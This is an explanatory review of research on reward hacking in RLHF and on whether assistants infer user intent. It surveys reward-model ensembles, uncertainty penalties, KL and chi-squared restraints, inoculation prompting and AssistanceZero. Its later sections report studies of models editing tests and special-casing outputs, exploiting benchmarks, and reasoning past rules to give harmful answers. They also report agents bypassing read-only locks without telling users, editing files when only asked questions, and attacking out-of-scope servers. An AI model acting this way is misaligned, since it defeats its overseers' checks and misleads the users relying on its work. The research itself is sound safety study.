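Eisenstein and colleagues at Google got less encouraging results. For two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, they used human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model. To measure how much the models in an ensemble differ, they pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times with different random seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

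These models performed nearly the same on familiar data. At the largest size, they agreed with the human choice between two summaries 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of under one percentage point across the 25. They disagreed more on new answers. Two reward models with different pretraining ranked a different answer highest out of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies. Models that shared their pretraining were more alike, and each tended to overrate the answers the other had ranked highest.

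Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When a single reward model chose summaries by best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model preferred them to the starting model's summaries 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 percent for one with separate pretraining. Taking the mean of the scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them. Taking the minimum, the rule most like IRD's planner, did worse overall.

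Even the best ensembles failed to stop five kinds of reward hacking:

- Assistants wrote answers as lists. About 8 percent of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, whether or not people had preferred them, but the share rose to roughly half during training.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied about twice as much from the original post, judging by the longest sequence of characters the two had in common.
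- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- Those summaries also dropped most of their numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise. If three models all give a padded summary 5 points, its mean and minimum are both 5 and its variance is zero. If each of five models independently had a 20 percent chance of overrating a bad answer, all five would overrate it only about once in 3,000 answers. But if the mistake came from something they share, such as their training data, all five would make it together 20 percent of the time. Optimisation makes this worse because it moves the language model towards answers the whole ensemble overrates, however rare they are at first. Eisenstein and colleagues pointed to earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary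 between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data.

The amount of reward hacking found also depends on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their models with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons, and again with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen them. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2. The set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced has a similar limitation. It treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it cannot reveal a habit that the gold model itself overrates.

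### One network with an averaged or uncertain score

An ensemble needs extra memory and has to run every answer through each reward model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their network weights to get a single model, which takes no more computation to score an answer than an ordinary reward model.

The averaged model gives only one score, however, so it leaves no minimum or variance to base caution on. In the Berkeley papers, the reward is a weighted sum of features, so averaging the weights gives exactly the mean of the scores, and answer A would beat answer B by 3.67 to 3. The match is not exact for a neural network, but averaging weights resembles the planner that averaged the three possible values of lava and drove into it. Averaging reduces errors that differ from model to model, but it does not show where they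 were large.

Bayesian reward models also use one network, but keep a measure of uncertainty for each answer. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model in the ordinary way and then looked at how quickly the fit to the human comparisons worsened as they changed each weight. If changing a weight hardly affects the fit, the data say little about it, and its uncertainty is large. The uncertainty about an answer's score is then

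Λ = gᵀ Σ g

where g lists how strongly the score depends on each weight, and Σ holds the uncertainties of the weights and how they vary together. Suppose a reward model had just two weights, one on politeness that the data pin down to within 0.1, and one on invented sources that could be off by 10 because raters never saw any. A polite answer without an invented source has a variance of 0.01, and an answer with one has a variance of about 100. Yang and colleagues subtracted either k·√Λ or k·Λ from the score, with k setting the strength of the penalty.

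This is much closer to IRD's posterior than an ensemble is, because it is wide where evidence is missing. But it shares the weakness of Lavaland's terrain classifier. If the network represents an invented source the same way as a real one, answers citing them get the same variance.

The tests used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, a proxy reward model with 70 million and a gold reward model with 7 billion. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score began to fall when best-of-n sampling chose from very many answers. The uncertainty penalty improved the gold score considerably. Ordinary ensembles also clearly beat the single model, and ensembles of Bayesian reward models did better still. Yang and colleagues wrote that their method also achieved the highest gold score in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but their detailed results are for best-of-n sampling.

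### How pessimistic to be

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like three separate rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that they are versions of one formula:

score = −τ · ln( average of exp(−Rᵢ/τ) )

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can shift belief towards the reward models with the lowest scores, but faces a penalty that grows with the size of the shift and is scaled by a number τ (tau). When τ is very large, the adversary changes nothing and the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, it gives the minimum. Answer A, with its scores of 5, 5 and 1, gets 3.48 when τ = 10 and 2.06 when τ = 1. Answer B stays at 3, so the preference switches from A to B when τ falls below about 2.9.

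If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). Scores of 5, 5 and 1 are far from a bell curve, and in such cases the penalty can lower the score too much. With λ = 1, it lowers answer A's score to 0.11, although no model scored the answer below 1. The exact formula gives 1.55 at the same setting. Hahami and colleagues still recommended the variance penalty for small ensembles, because finer corrections are hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent.

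They also proposed setting τ by default to κ, the strength of the ordinary KL penalty, so that developers would have one fewer number to tune. They ran no experiments, and admitted that τ and κ serve different purposes and need not be equal.

Their derivation also shows that uncertainty alone does not lead to caution. If a developer averages over the possible rewards, as Bayes' rule suggests for this kind of training, the minus signs in the formula become plus signs. Uncertainty then raises Answer A's score above its mean, to 4.60 at τ = 1, because the chance of a high reward counts for more than the chance of a low one. In Lavaland too, the robot avoided lava only because its designers had added worst-case planning to the inference.

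### Disagreement between people

The methods so far deal with gaps in the evidence that more comparisons could fill, but people also disagree, and more comparisons do not change that. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions she received or what kind of mistake she tends to make.

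In their example, a company trains an assistant to help students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 percent of the customers are well off and would lose 1 point by reading about it, while the other 20 percent would gain 10. Telling everyone is worth 1.2 points on average. But four in five customers prefer an answer that leaves out the grant, so a standard reward model scores that answer higher, by ln 4 or about 1.4 points.

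The standard method measures how often people prefer an answer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to another one. Borda count is a voting rule under which voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, so a rater who wants more influence over the model has a reason to answer dishonestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone, because the comparisons do not contain enough information.

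Their remedy was a reward model that predicts a spread of values for each answer. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

−ln Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

for each pair in which a rater preferred A. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If A's mean is 2 points higher and both standard deviations are 1, the model expects raters to prefer A 92 percent of the time. If the standard deviation of A is 3, the figure falls to 74 percent. The network can therefore account for divided opinions by widening the spread instead of shrinking the gap. Another version predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of values.

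Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on a public dataset from Anthropic. Half its raters had chosen the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one, but the data given to the reward model doesn't show which criterion a rater used. They took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher. They also measured how often the models' scores matched people's judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

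| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged by its lowest 1 percent | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of values, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its lowest 1 percent | 13.4% | 66.2% |

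Predicting a spread helped only when Siththaranjan and colleagues used it cautiously, by scoring each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution. A harmful but useful answer has a wide spread because the two groups of raters judged such answers differently. If its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 3, it scores about −5, which is lower than the score of about −1.2 for a refusal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows which answers a reward model prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these scores, so they did not test whether the advantage would persist after optimisation.

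They stressed that this spread does not measure uncertainty caused by limited data. If raters never saw an invented source, the model may still predict a narrow spread for an answer that contains one. Caution about divided opinions also has a drawback that caution about lava does not. The lowest 1 percent of the distribution reflects the raters who dislike an answer most, so the Pell Grant information might still be left out if a few people strongly objected to it.

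### Restraining the language model instead

The usual way to limit reward hacking is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that in their set-up the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty prevented over-optimisation but reduced quality.

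Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), working at Berkeley, gave this kind of restraint a theoretical basis in *Correlated Proxies*. They argued, much as in IRD, that designers usually write a reward that works for the range of behaviour they imagine. In IRD, the robot then infers what else the designer might have wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues instead kept the trained system near the behaviour the designer had in mind.

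Laidlaw and colleagues called a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy. They defined reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the starting policy. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles and the true reward was a short total commute, which are correlated when cars drive as people usually do. A program trained on average speed learned to block a motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

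They proved a limit on how badly this can go:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the starting policy, and ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. It is the average ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's actions, minus one. If ρ = 0.8, the proxy has risen by 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound falls to about −0.38, and the theorem no longer rules out a loss.

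This led them to recommend two changes to the usual penalty. One is to replace KL with χ², which penalizes extreme changes far more heavily. If the trained model has made some odd sentence 1,000 times likelier, that sentence counts as ln 1,000, or 6.9, in the average that gives the KL divergence, and as 999 in the average that gives χ². The other is to compare the situations that the two policies end up in, as well as their actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a program that gave slightly less insulin than the starting policy at every step let the patient's blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range, though each action was almost the same. For a chatbot that answers a single message, comparing situations is equivalent to comparing actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two comparisons to differ once language models hold long conversations or use tools.

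The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the insulin figures in thousands. For the language model, a larger reward model supplied the true reward.

| Training | Language model | Insulin treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no restraint | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | same as above | −47.6 |
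| Trained on the true reward | not run | −43.4 |

For insulin, the two penalties that compared only actions did not improve on the starting policy, while the penalty that also compared situations achieved most of the possible improvement. For the language model, every method prevented the collapse, and the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between runs with KL. The figures are for each method at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could find because they knew the true reward. The right strength depends on ρ, and a developer who could measure ρ would already know a good deal about the true reward.

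Limiting how far a model moves from its starting point also misses some of the hacks that ensembles miss. Suppose a language model starts out writing lists 8 percent of the time and training raises this to 50 percent. Because lists were already fairly common, the model can make that change at a KL divergence of only about 0.6, while many of the reinforcement-learning runs in these studies went tens of units further. The change might not even count as reward hacking under the definition used by Laidlaw and colleagues, since readers may still prefer the list-filled answers to the starting model's.

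Eisenstein and colleagues regarded the two remedies as complementary. A developer wants the model to move away from its starting point when the reward is reliable, but a KL penalty discourages change whether or not it is. The two remedies can also be equivalent. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers all the reward models that would give similar scores to the starting model's answers, and works out the lowest score any of them could give a new answer. This equals the original score minus a penalty that grows with the new answer's distance from the usual ones, so penalising distance in this way is worst-case planning without an ensemble. If the starting model's answers vary in length with a standard deviation of 50 words, an answer 250 words longer than average is five standard deviations away and gets five times the penalty of one 50 words longer.

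### Recent results and use in products

Most newer methods for handling reward uncertainty aim to improve the estimates or make them easier to compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) addresses a weakness in GRPO, a popular training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and treats all their scores as equally reliable. Its method gives unreliable scores less influence, and the paper reports less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three public datasets. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, targeted the errors that ensembles share, such as a preference for long answers. Their reward model builds each score from a small number of separate factors, which is meant to remove irrelevant ones like length, and they also reported less over-optimisation.

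*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6 percent fewer cases of reward hacking, but in grid worlds like those the Berkeley group used in 2017, not in language models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes ensembles and averaged weights as more robust when the answers change but still prone to blind spots that training can exploit.

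It is unknown whether any company uses reward uncertainty to train the assistants it sells, and a company could do so without announcing it. The studies above used research models, mostly with a few billion parameters or fewer. Eisenstein, Ramé and several of their colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, so a leading laboratory has investigated ensembles and weight averaging, but its products may not use them. There is better evidence that companies restrain models with a KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues called it the industry standard, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of training assistants with it. Neither remedy has solved reward hacking, which Hahami and colleagues still described in June 2026 as the bottleneck of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

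## Do today's assistants treat an instruction or a reward as evidence of intent?

Today's assistants only partly treat an instruction or a reward as evidence of intent. Language models can often work out what a person meant by a flawed instruction or test, but in several recent experiments they followed it literally anyway or did more than the person had asked. A model can learn from its training text what people usually mean, but its behavior depends heavily on what its later training rewarded.

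### Assumptions that come with the text

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot reveal what a person wants without some normative assumptions about people. Armstrong later argued that language models supply these assumptions, because models absorb them from the human writing they are trained on.

Armstrong was responding to Russell, who doubted that the theorem mattered in practice. Russell pointed to a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake. Armstrong agreed about that game, but said he had sometimes tried to lose to his young daughter and failed because she missed the trick he had left for her. An observer needs to know who is playing and what is at stake to tell the two cases apart.

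Armstrong described both situations to GPT-3. It answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win when he made a weak queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, but that he probably cared more about his daughter enjoying the game when he made the same move against her. The test was easy because the second prompt mentioned that he was trying to encourage her.

In Bayesian terms, the language model supplies the prior. Suppose a player makes a weak move with probability 0.2 if he wants to win and 0.6 if he wants to lose. If the context makes it 99 percent likely that he wants to win, the weak move lowers that to 97 percent, but if the context makes it 40 percent likely, the same move lowers it to 18 percent.

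One commenter on Armstrong's argument noted that text rarely links an action to its goal, and that when it does, the description is often incomplete because goals are hard to put into words. The commenter suggested having a language model predict behaviour from candidate goals, then looking for the goals that best predict what the person did. This would be inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with the language model as the model of the human, but the candidate goals would still have to be written in words.

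Another commenter got the same sensible answers from a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, but the original version gave a wide range of unhelpful ones. The useful assumptions may therefore depend partly on whom a company hires to give feedback and what it tells them. Armstrong warned that a system told to "ensure human flourishing" would have an easier task if it could change what those words mean. A separate system could interpret the words, but the first could then gain by fooling it, much as language models exploit reward models.

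### When the tests contradict the instruction

Coding tasks can test whether a model acts on what a person evidently meant. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the automated tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, a test might expect the answer 3 where the task description implies 2. They told the models to follow the description over the tests, so a model could pass only by disobeying that instruction.

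On tasks taken from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of those with one altered test and 54 percent of those with two contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote code that returned a special answer for the test's input.

On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt told them only to follow the description and leave the tests alone. When it also told them to look for flawed tests, and to stop and explain any they found, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent. The longer prompt added nothing about what the program should do. GPT-5 could evidently recognise a bad test, but usually didn't act on this unless told to.

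Zhong and colleagues also reduced cheating on the larger tasks with contradictory tests by letting the models end the attempt and flag the problem for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

Cheating rates in one test are a poor guide to cheating rates in another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants loopholes in 21 text games, found that a model's tendency to exploit one kind of loophole did not predict its behaviour with other kinds.

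Newer models have not steadily improved either. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for passes that models earned by exploiting the benchmark, often by finding the reference solution in a project's stored history. On one benchmark, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The models ran under different conditions, so the figures describe only those runs.

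Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had passed 12 of those 13 by exploiting the benchmark. A model that stops cheating can therefore get a lower score, and training on that score would push it back towards cheating.

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) also describes agents that sometimes consider a design that meets a requirement, then find a reason to accept one that doesn't. Asking the agent to report such choices and check each one against the task description raised its success rate by an average of about 5 percent on one benchmark and 7 percent on the hard part of another.

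### Changing what a reward teaches

Developers might try to prevent cheating by first training a model to follow a rule against it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes. Without the earlier training on rules, the same reinforcement learning raised the model's rate of cheating on altered programming problems from 3 to 38 percent. The models trained on the rules also learned to cheat, even when part of the reward was for following the rules.

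In a parallel experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The models trained on the rules reasoned that the rules did not apply before giving 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the model without that training.

Another approach, inoculation prompting, leaves the faulty reward or training data alone and changes the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming answers that passed the visible test by hard-coding its expected result. During training, they added an instruction to the prompt that asked for this, such as a request for code that works "only" on the given test. When they tested the model on new problems with the instruction removed, it cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than a model trained on the same answers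 without the instruction.

The method also reduced toxic replies, agreement with users' wrong answers, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour worked much worse, so the effect did not come merely from changing the prompt. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution were correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it were. All four experiments trained the model to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning.

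*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains the effect as "explaining away". If the prompt already accounts for an answer, training has less reason to change the model to produce it. Apart from a scale and a constant, the reward implied by the training signal is

r(y) = ln( q(y) / π₀(y | C) )

where q(y) is the probability of answer y in the behaviour that the signal favours, and π₀(y | C) is its probability under the starting model with prompt C.

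In the example of Alice's three tests for a sorting program, suppose the signal favours stored answers and real sorting programs equally, while the starting model writes stored answers 1 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt. The implied reward for a stored answer is then ln 99, or about 4.6 units, higher than for a real program. If a prompt that asks only for the three tests to pass makes the model store answers 40 percent of the time, the gap falls to ln 1.5, or about 0.4 units, so training under that prompt teaches the model much less about storing answers.

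This resembles inverse reward design (IRD), because in both methods the meaning of a reward depends on its context. A reward for passing the three tests is weak evidence that Alice likes stored answers if the prompt asked for them. But inoculation prompting gives the model no posterior over what she might have meant, and the developer has to describe the bad behaviour in advance, so it offers no obvious protection against a problem that nobody has thought of, like the lava.

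Tan and others' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which uses another version of the method, suggests that a model may learn to show the unwanted trait only when a trigger is present. Later tests support this. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models were trained by reinforcement learning with a hint about a loophole. They exploited it nearly 100 percent of the time when given the hint and almost never without it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts after inoculation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) concludes that the method makes a behaviour less common by default but leaves it accessible.

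According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has nevertheless reported applying the method to two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The same paper cites work that found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### An assistant that does not know the goal

Berkeley researchers have also trained an assistant that is uncertain about what its user wants, as in the cooperative game of 2016. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Minecraft in which a person can see the plan of a house and the assistant cannot. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. A correct action earns both players a point, and a wrong one loses both a point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies of such games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

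A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, did badly. Early in training, the assistant's blocks were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after adjustments, it built only 7 percent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated guessing the goal from acting on the guess. They extended AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves, with a neural network that also predicts

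- which type of block belongs at each position,
- what the person will do next.

The search uses these predictions to estimate the value of each action. If the network gives a block a 70 percent chance of being right, placing it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, while placing one with a 40 percent chance loses 0.2. Unlike the averaging planner in Lavaland, the assistant can also wait, because it predicts that the person's next moves will give it more information. It built 27 percent of the house and reduced a simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

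The simulated person had to behave like a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues found that human models trained only to maximise reward, including a roughly Boltzmann-rational one, predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best approach combined imitation of 18 recorded building sessions with a search for actions that earned reward.

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the expert. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Its ability to learn from corrections impressed them. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke others like them.

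The results depend on a setting where the researchers knew every goal during training and could score each block. The assistant also learned what houses look like from the same collection that supplied the test houses. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they considered hard to apply to the game. For language models, they propose treating messages as moves and hiding a description of the task, or a set of tests, from the assistant, which would give it a reason to ask questions. They left testing this proposal to future work.

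### What users leave behind

The assistant in Minecraft treats every block a person places or breaks as evidence of intent. Users of coding assistants leave similar evidence when they rewrite a line or undo a change. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, rewriting a line means choosing the new line over the assistant's. Leaving a line alone is weaker evidence, because the person may not have read it. Suppose 80 percent of an assistant's lines are good, and Alice reads half of them and rewrites every bad one she reads. A line she leaves alone is 89 percent likely to be good, but an assistant that assumes she read every line would calculate 100 percent.

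*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and classified how agents departed from what developers wanted. The agent broke a constraint in 38 percent of these departures and misread the developer's intent in 27 percent, for example by building an endlessly scrolling list when the developer wanted separate pages. Some agents kept ignoring an instruction after the developer had objected several times.

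Existing files can also be evidence of what the user wants, like the intact vase in Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). If a file is read-only, somebody may have locked it on purpose. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether agents treat such a lock as a limit. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a language model play the user from there. When the agents needed to change a locked file, the three models tested each bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 percent of the sessions. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified one lock as a deliberate protection, then removed it without telling the user.

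A lock could also be a mistake, so Lim and Neo added a written project rule against changing read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped getting round the lock completely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, it described the rule as a "hard constraint" in its reasoning before looking for a way past it.

### Doing more than the user asked

An assistant can also read too much into a message. When the simulated user in Lim and Neo's study only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one case, Kimi K3 edited the file after reasoning that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution". Some of the changes affected only comments or documents, and the human who checked a sample did not count these as a problem.

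The model in that case considered the literal reading but acted on the other one, though it could have asked the user in one message. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior when they made instructions for managing computer systems less clear. The agents mostly guessed what the user meant rather than failing at the tasks. In a small example from *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), two agents interpreted the same range of signal strengths differently, and neither pointed out the ambiguity.

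Models follow stated limits better than limits they have to infer. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that held the only copy of some important passwords. When the prompt specified what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code never went beyond the task. Without that statement, it went beyond the task in 17.1 percent of runs. It may therefore have been following the text of the permission rather than working out what the user would want.

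Agents have also broken limits that they had recognised. Khursheed and colleagues pointed to a 2026 evaluation during which OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authorisation and used them to build a benchmark.

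The software around a model can make it more cautious. Qu and colleagues compared four coding products. With OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, agents went beyond the task in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent with the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the product, so much of its caution came from the product's rules about asking.
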